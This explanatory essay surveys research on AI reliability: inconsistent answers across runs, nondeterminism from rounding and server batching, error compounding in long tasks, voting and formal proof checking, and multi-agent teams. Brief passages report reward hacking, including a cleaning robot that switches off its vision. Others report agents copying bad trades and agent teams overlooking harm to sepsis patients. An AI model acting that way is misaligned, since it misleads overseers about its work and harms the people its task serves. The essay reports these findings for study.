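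Graham and colleagues tested 16 chat models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 175 short questions. They asked each question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a fraction p of the answers falls into each group, the spread is

H = −Σ p log p,

and e raised to the power H gives the effective number of positions. Twenty answers split evenly between two incompatible positions would score 2. The chat models averaged about 1.06, and each took a single position on between 71 and 94 per cent of the questions.

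The researchers chose clear questions that mattered, because even a perfectly coherent agent may vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference. This is a further reason for caution about the safety questions in Hägele and colleagues' study, since a model that must choose between two options may alternate for either reason.

Results on longer tasks are less reassuring. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer-service and general-assistant tasks, five times per task. Their consistency score is the average across tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs on every task scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.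 Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The score also favours some weak models, because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect 1.

More capable models can also be more consistent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models over 8,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and the most consistent. It averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, compared with 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Together, the newer studies don't support a general rule that more capable models are less consistent. The contrast between results on short questions and long tasks fits the link between length and inconsistency, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm that link.

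### Why longer runs might scatter more

Hägele and colleagues didn't test the cause, but they suggest that random deviations build up during a run unless something corrects them. This can't be the whole explanation, because consistent errors build up too and can eventually outgrow the random ones. Suppose each step adds an independent error with an average of 0.1 and a variance of 1. After 10 steps, bias² is 1 and variance is 10, so variance makes up 91 per cent of the total. After 1,000 steps, bias² is 10,000 and variance is 1,000, so variance makes up 9 per cent.

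The share of error due to variance rises with task length if consistent errors stay fixed while random slips become more likely. For example, a model might have a false belief that makes it always choose the same wrong answer on 5 per cent of questions. On the rest, it has a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step, and a slip is equally likely to lead to each of three wrong answers. By the squared-error formula, its error-incoherence is about 47 per cent when questions take five steps and 65 per cent when they take 50. Real tasks may or may not follow this pattern, depending on what the model gets wrong and whether it detects its errors.

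Studies of individual runs suggest how the scatter arises. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs by 11 families of leading models. Random sampling seemed to make capable agents drift away from the tool calls that successful runs had in common. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined a small model on competition mathematics and found that errors often began early, then spread through steps that made sense locally. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) allows for both patterns. A model may commit early to a wrong path, or never settle on a path while its uncertainty grows. Early commitment produces variance if attempts commit to different wrong paths, but bias if they all commit to the same one.

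Hägele and colleagues also give a more abstract reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a dynamical system, and only a tiny share of all possible dynamical systems optimise for a fixed goal. RobertM quotes a response by Claude Opus 4.5 that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, which language models do. The argument is therefore a good reason to think that consistency has to come from training, but not that training can't produce it.

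### Whether finite agents must be inconsistent

Being finite doesn't make an agent random. A pocket calculator has very little memory, yet it makes the same rounding error every time it repeats a calculation. In principle, a developer could fix the random numbers that a language model uses to choose its tokens, so that it always gave the same answer to the same prompt. A model that had been right half the time on every question would then always be right on about half the questions and always wrong on the rest. Its error-incoherence would drop to zero, but its accuracy would not improve.

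Error-incoherence therefore measures what share of a model's error varies between attempts, not whether the model makes errors or how often. Limited knowledge and computation may make some error unavoidable on a given task, but they don't determine how much of that error varies.

Training can greatly change consistency without changing those limits. Graham and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with versions of it that they had trained further on narrow datasets, using other researchers' methods. When asked "Who are you?" 20 times, the original took the same position every time. A version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities, and it averaged about 2.4 effective positions per question across all the questions. This version also lost 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, so some of the inconsistency may come from general damage. But several other versions became less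 consistent without losing mathematical ability. For two versions trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of harmless data restored consistency to the original level.

### Redundancy for random errors, training for consistent ones

The obvious way to reduce random errors is to have the model answer repeatedly and combine its answers. Voting can work even better than averaging. Averaging the half-right model's answers leaves its bias² at 1/3, however many times it tries. But a vote among enough attempts will almost always pick the right answer, because that answer gets about three times as many votes as any other.

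Extra votes lose their value when the voters share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of an average over J AI judges, each with error variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between their errors:

variance = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, is 0.2, ten judges are only as useful as about 3.6 independent ones, and no number of judges is more useful than five independent ones. Using models from different companies may help less than a developer hopes. Hägele and colleagues cite research showing that larger models make more correlated errors even across companies. A unit test or a calculation by ordinary software is less likely to share a language model's mistakes.

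Agreement between attempts is therefore useful evidence that an answer is correct, but not proof. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard question, and automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30 per cent of those 52 were correct answers phrased differently, but more than half of the 61 were still wrong.

Some actions, such as sending a payment or deleting a database, can't be repeated and averaged. An operator can instead have the agent produce several plans before it acts, and ask a person to decide when the plans conflict. This adds cost and delay, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo.

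Fixing consistent errors requires changing the data, the training or the objective. For example, the developers of the cleaning robot that switches off its vision would have to change its reward. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a failure to learn the training objective and a mismatch between that objective and what the developers intended. They expect greater capability to reduce both variance and the failure to learn, so the mismatch would become the main source of error where developers specify the objective badly. They therefore recommend more research on misspecified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend.

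Repeating a failed task can help a developer decide how to respond. If an agent makes the same mistake in all 30 runs, its training or instructions probably need to change. If it makes three unrelated mistakes in 30 runs, a vote across runs or an outside check may be enough. But if it takes the same harmful action in three of the 30 runs, the developer should look for a cause before relying on a vote, even though 90 per cent of that error counts as variance.

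## Different answers to the same question

In practice, a language model's answers to the same prompt vary even when developers set it to always choose the most probable token, which should make the answers identical. In its September 2025 report *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced these differences to rounding and removed them. Rounding is a direct result of finite memory, because a computer can store only so many digits of each number.

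### How rounding changes an answer

Most of the numbers in a language model are in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Real systems use binary digits, but three decimal digits are enough to show the problem. Suppose a computer has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. The exact answer is 1012.

- From left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000. The same thing happens with the second and third 4, so the total is 1000.
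- In pairs, 1000 + 4 again rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 is 8. The total is then 1008, which rounds to 1010.

With ordinary computer precision, Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

A language model producing text rarely uses the kind of addition whose order depends on which of a graphics processor's many parallel cores finishes first. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave exactly the same result each time. Many engineers thought this timing explained why the order varied, but according to the report, it does not for language models.

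The order depends instead on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a request that needs the sum of a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the program splits the sum between two of them and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, every core has enough to do, so a single core adds all four numbers in order. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the difference looks random to them.

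A difference in the last digit usually doesn't affect the text. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token and stopping after 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so this kind of instability can occur without a false statement.

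The load on a server can affect whether a model's answer is right. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that varying only this load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 per cent.

The fix is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab had to do this for three operations that involve long sums. One is attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. With 1,000 earlier tokens, a standard program might split the work into four parts of 250, or into a different number of parts if that would keep the cores busier. The new program always uses the same part size. If that size is 256, it splits the 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and a last one of 232. After the fix, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

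The repair made the system slower. In a separate test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the standard programs, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention program.

### The cost and the limits of the repair

Developers of the software that runs language models adopted the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a repeatable mode for the serving program SGLang later the same month. Another serving program, vLLM, now has one too. However, *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that lost speed may be why operators mostly use these modes for debugging and verification. In its test, one request that needed a repeatable answer cut the output rate of a batch of 11 requests by 56 per cent.

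Several teams have since reduced this slowdown. Zhao, Yang and colleagues keep the fast standard programs but process each prompt separately, then fill every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. This produced 15 to 324 per cent more output than vLLM's repeatable mode, though it wastes a lot of work when there are few users. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch size. Xin and colleagues fix only the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard one, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into SGLang and vLLM.

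Repeatable answers do take longer to produce, so someone who considers this instability inherent could argue that an agent with limited time has to give up some repeatability for speed. But these results show that most of the slowdown came from how engineers had written the software. An operator can get repeatable answers by accepting that they take 17 per cent longer.

The repeatable modes don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested them by varying the batch, the way the server divided up a prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every type of test with Gemma 3 4B. The paper also presents a system with a computer-checked proof that none of these variations can change the result. The system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof assumes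 that some parts work correctly, including the compiler that translates the programs for the graphics processor.

The diagonal proof about hallucination limits what any model can do, but this proof gives a fairly narrow guarantee about a finite machine. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition and still give wrong answers. Zhao, Yang and colleagues add that their guarantee doesn't cover a change of hardware, software version or number format.

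Small numerical differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers and another recalculates their probabilities to update the model. Xin and colleagues found that, without the repair, the two programs agreed exactly on only 1.0 to 47.7 per cent of tokens. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, such a mismatch made the model's reward collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the two programs agreed exactly or when the researchers applied a standard statistical correction.

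After the repair, the computer works with the same number of digits and still makes rounding errors, but it makes the same ones every time. Engineers can therefore sometimes remove a failure caused by a finite resource without adding more of that resource. The dependence on order also comes from the choice of number format. Whole numbers that fit in the computer's memory have the same sum in any order, but engineers prefer floating point because it can represent both very large and very small numbers.

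### Changing the wording

A repeatable model is guaranteed to give the same answer only when the prompt is exactly the same. If a user rewords the question, the model starts from different tokens and does a different calculation. Adding the numbers in a fixed order can't ensure that the two calculations lead to the same answer.

In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of repeating and rewording a request. They gave three models 150 tasks that involved calling a software tool with the right inputs, and set the models to choose the most probable token at each step. The four rewordings were trivial, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools provided.

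They report that rewording had 11 to 58 times as much effect as repetition. This overstates the difference. For repetition they measured the variation in a model's score on the whole test, and for rewording the variation on individual tasks, which would be about 12 times as large even if rewording had no effect. Their data allow a fairer comparison, of how often two attempts at the same task had different results:

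| Model | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.1% | about 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 1% | about 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 1% | about 3.5% |

Rewording clearly affected two of the models but had no visible effect on Llama 3.3 70B. No model's average score moved by more than about two percentage points, because the tasks a model gained under a new wording roughly offset those it lost. A leaderboard that reported only average scores would not show this effect.

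A test with a single wording can therefore be misleading about which questions a model gets right. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions, using 32 versions of the prompt that differed in wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. A single version identified a model's difficult questions with a reliability of at most 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging all 32 versions raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.

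People also change their answers when a question is reworded, sometimes more often than models do. According to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people answered differently worded questions about values consistently around 85 per cent of the time. One model did so about 90 per cent of the time and eight others 100 per cent. Those eight are also finite, so limited resources alone don't make an agent's answers depend on wording. But consistency across wordings doesn't guarantee coherent views. The model that scored 90 per cent also gave contradictory responses to about 21 per cent of opposing statements about personality.

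### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions correctly every time. Its benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

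The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a family of four versions of a question counted only if the model got all four right on repeated attempts, the five models' average fell to 85.8 per cent. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent.

The stricter score is still higher than it would be if errors were spread evenly. Each family requires 16 answers, four attempts at each of four versions. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right in only about 61 per cent of families. The best models' errors must therefore be concentrated in certain families.

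Kelly and colleagues also found that the five best models could answer every question correctly at least once in four tries. Some of those answers may have been lucky, since a model guessing between four mugs and five will sometimes be right. But a model that succeeds on one attempt generally had enough knowledge and computation, so its failure on the next attempt needs another explanation.

These scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if a failure would look absurd and at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The benchmark also doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because a variation with different objects may have a different answer and may be harder. Making the models repeatable wouldn't necessarily raise their scores, since a repeatable model can be wrong every time.

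Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, partly because 316 of the 544 questions (58 per cent) include an image, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). Extra reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with text and symbols. A model may misread the picture at the start and then reason carefully from the misreading. The misreading could come from a limit on how much visual detail the model takes in or from a weakness in its training, and the scores don't show which.

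The order of addition explains why an unchanged prompt can get different answers, but not why a model can count the mugs in one picture and miscount them in the next. No known fix for this second problem is as complete as the one for rounding. For now, a developer can test a model on several versions of each question and give credit only when it answers every version correctly. Once the model is in use, a program can ask it an important question in two or three wordings and refer the question to a person if the answers disagree. As with voting, this won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

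## Long tasks built from unreliable steps

A model that answers 97 per cent of easy questions correctly is useful for single questions, but an agent may have to get hundreds of steps right in a row. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a task that needs all 100 steps to be right will succeed about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A task of 1,000 such steps will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Anyone who thinks language models will always make some mistakes can use this arithmetic to argue that they must fail at long tasks.

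The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that nobody corrects them. If a model were wrong at every step in one run out of 100 and right at every step in the other 99, it would still be 99 per cent reliable per step, but 99 per cent of its runs would succeed. And a programmer may make dozens of mistakes in a day and still deliver a working program, because they find and fix most of them when the program fails to run.

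Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same two assumptions to reach a more hopeful conclusion. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the longest task a model can complete half the time has about

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. This is 69 steps when p is 99 per cent, 693 when it is 99.9 per cent and 6,931 when it is 99.99 per cent. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single questions, can therefore make tasks ten times as long feasible.

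### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the chance of error stays the same. They gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan of its own, and it had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

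All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but accuracy on each turn fell as the conversation went on. The best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, which had 32 billion parameters, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

The growing length of the context explained part of the fall. To test whether the models' own mistakes also contributed, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It resembles the goal drift at Apex Capital,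 where agents copied the bad trades in their context.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. When they could think before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. A turn counted as accurate if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The improvement may be because reinforcement learning had trained these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation of the text. Their written reasoning also didn't refer back to earlier answers.

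Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning could add 432.

Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped, but this works only for tasks where those turns contain everything the model needs. Telling models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because the checking filled up the context. Sinha and colleagues present their findings as observations about current models, "not inherent properties of transformers".

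An error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time and number each one. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one of the model's earlier counts, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. But when each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to that count within two steps, again in all 20 runs. A developer can therefore have ordinary software keep the count and remind the model of it at every step.

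### Tasks that take people hours

Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than most work. For a more realistic measure, the evaluation organisation METR times people on tasks such as software projects and gives the same tasks to models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

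If each minute of human work counts as one step and nobody corrects errors, a one-hour horizon corresponds to an error rate of about 1.2 per cent per step, and a 27-hour horizon to about 0.04 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from agents fixing their own mistakes rather than making fewer, and a time horizon doesn't measure the two separately. Either way, an argument that assumes a fixed error rate will soon be out of date.

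But a 50 per cent success rate is too low for many uses. If the error rate is constant, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes or less.

The measurements are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. In an earlier version of its test, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tasks with automatic scoring are much tidier than real work. Naam points to data from inside OpenAI and Google that suggest shorter horizons on the companies' own work and, at OpenAI, slower growth than the forecasts predicted.

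### A million moves without an error

Models can complete longer tasks even without becoming more accurate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without special training in reasoning, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player has to move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When the Apple researchers asked leading models of 2025 to write out the whole solution, success rates collapsed beyond five or six discs.

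Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent. For every move, their program does the following:

1. It gives a fresh copy of the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format.
3. It keeps asking new copies until one answer has k more votes than any other.
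4. It passes the winning position to the agents responsible for the next move.

The strategy is to move the smallest disc clockwise to the next peg if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. No agent receives the full history, so the context can't fill up with earlier mistakes for the model to copy.

To see why voting works so well, suppose the model is right 99 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and every error gives the same wrong answer. A right vote is then 99 times as likely as a wrong one. If a sequence of votes puts the right answer ahead by three, such as right, wrong, right, right, right, swapping every vote puts the wrong answer ahead by three. The original sequence has three more right votes than wrong ones, so it is 99³ times as likely as the swapped one. This is true of every such pair, so the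 right answer wins with odds of 99³, or about 970,000, to 1.

For a task of s steps, the chance of a perfect run is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With p at 99 per cent, the results for 20 discs are:

| Lead required (k) | Odds of choosing the right move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | about 10,500 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | about 107 | almost 0 |
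| 3 | about 970,000 to 1 | about 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | about 96 million to 1 | about 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the lead from three to four takes about one extra vote per move. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a 30-disc puzzle, with over a billion moves, would need a lead of only six for a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The chance of failure never reaches zero, but under these assumptions a developer can make it as small as they like with a modest number of extra votes.

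GPT-4.1 mini made fewer errors than the model in this example, getting roughly one in 1,000 answers of normal length wrong. Without voting, it would still have made about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly.

### Errors that votes share

In practice the errors were not fully independent. The error rate rose to about 10 per cent once an answer was longer than roughly 700 tokens, so the researchers set a limit of 750. At move 539,011, for instance, an agent overlooked that one disc was underneath another. It concluded that three moves were legal when only one was, and repeated itself until it ran out of space. Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same moves. Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which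 the first two votes were both wrong.

Move 10,241 still needed 18 votes. The prompt lists the discs on each peg from bottom to top, and in both of the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model mistook the bottom disc on a peg for the top one. The two answers contained the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so they counted as separate answers in the vote.

If the model usually gave the same wrong answer on a move, extra votes would make failure more likely. With a 40 per cent chance of being right and the same wrong answer every other time, the right answer would win 23 per cent of the time if the winner needed a lead of three votes, and less than 2 per cent of the time if it needed a lead of ten. One such move in a million could ruin the run. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that a quirk in one wording doesn't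 affect every vote.

### Which tasks can be split

The Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to this method. An agent needs to know only the current position and the previous move. Each step has one right answer in a fixed format, so a program can count identical votes. All the steps are similar, and the error rate stayed much the same as the researchers added discs. Because they knew the right answers in advance, they could also estimate the error rate from a sample of steps and choose the lead before paying for the full run.

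Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can solve the same puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan, and they supplied the plan themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can find a good plan or divide up an unfamiliar problem. In preliminary work, they had agents decide how to split up multiplication problems and vote on the proposals. The system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers.

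Many tasks don't split so neatly. A lawyer who drafts a contract has to keep earlier clauses in mind while writing later ones, and two good drafts of the same clause will rarely match word for word. A scientist may not know the next step until the current experiment is finished. Giving each agent a longer piece of work doesn't solve the problem, because voting then takes much more computation. If one answer contained 1,000 moves, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right.

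Voting can also help very little on tasks that look suitable. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote at each turn of their adding task, Gemma 3 12B improved only marginally. One likely reason is that every vote was based on the same long history, so whatever caused an error in one attempt could cause it again in the next. By contrast, Meyerson and colleagues' agents started afresh on each move and worked through it in writing.

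### Pairing a fallible model with a sound checker

Voting requires the right answer to be the most common one. With a sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a wrong answer, the right answer has to appear only once. A model that is right on 1 per cent of its attempts, independently, has a 99 per cent chance of producing a right answer within 459 attempts. If no right answer appears, the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one.

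A detector trained on examples also makes mistakes, so it isn't sound. Software that checks mathematical proofs is much closer to sound. In the proof language Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and a program verifies each step. The check is equally reliable whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable model wrote the proof.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, posed in 2008. Roughly, the theorem is that a quantum computer can't have an exponential advantage over an ordinary one on most random data, because such data lack the hidden patterns that quantum computers exploit. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), PSI's system ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day.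 AI models also wrote the Lean version. Two independent implementations of Lean checked the four final theorems and found no gaps or added assumptions.

A proof is a long task that a single bad step can ruin. In 2019 the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein released a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they retracted it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, an intermediate result on which the proof relied. The proof checker Lean would not have accepted a proof of that lemma with a gap in it.

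Lean can't determine whether a theorem is the one its author meant to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about all prime numbers but mistakenly writes "all even primes greater than 2". There are no such numbers, so almost any statement about them is true, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. PSI's documentation leaves a human reader to confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture. Lean also didn't check the accompanying paper, and one of the theorems depends on a result by other researchers that PSI didn't translate into Lean.

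These checks still take people far less work than going through the whole proof, since a theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct, noting that it had a Lean version and that leading researchers had explained the result.

Few everyday tasks have a checker this good. Software tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, and no program can prove that a summary of a patient's history leaves out nothing important. Formal proof can help with part of a task, but someone still has to specify the right property to prove. A program proven never to exceed a drug's maximum dose could still recommend the wrong drug.

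### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Without a sound checker, developers often have agents review one another's work. As with voting, extra reviewers add little if they all skip the same test.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to favour.

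The teams' programs missed more cases than a single agent's programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share they caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. More capable models don't always have larger gaps, though. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

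The researchers had another model read the records of each run. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was harming patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The agents mostly kept to their assigned parts, as developers often want, but as a result none took charge of the whole task.

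Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems across the system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models on the sepsis task. The most effective change was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file. This brought the teams back to about the single-agent level on the sepsis task. It also worked for most models on the recommender, but only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

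One copy of the same model did better alone, so a lack of ability can't explain these results. Splitting a task succeeded in one experiment and caused trouble in the other partly because the work fits together differently. If every move in the Towers of Hanoi is right, the whole solution is right, so no agent needs to look at all of it. A sepsis program, however, can miss patients even though each of its eight parts does what the manager asked. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that narrow tasks would make AI safer, because people could audit each agent more easily and agents would find it harder to collude. But the sepsis results show that an agent concerned only with its own part may overlook or ignore harm that the whole system causes.

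Requiring a test of the finished system would probably not be enough. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis runs, whether any agent had tested the whole program accounted for about a quarter of the gap between teams and single agents. Adding whether any agent had noticed harm raised the figure to about 30 per cent, and adding whether any agent had tried to fix the harm raised it to 84 per cent. This analysis can't prove what caused the gap, and the same behaviours explained less of the gap on the recommender task. Still, it suggests that a developer should make one agent or person responsible for both running the test and fixing what it finds.
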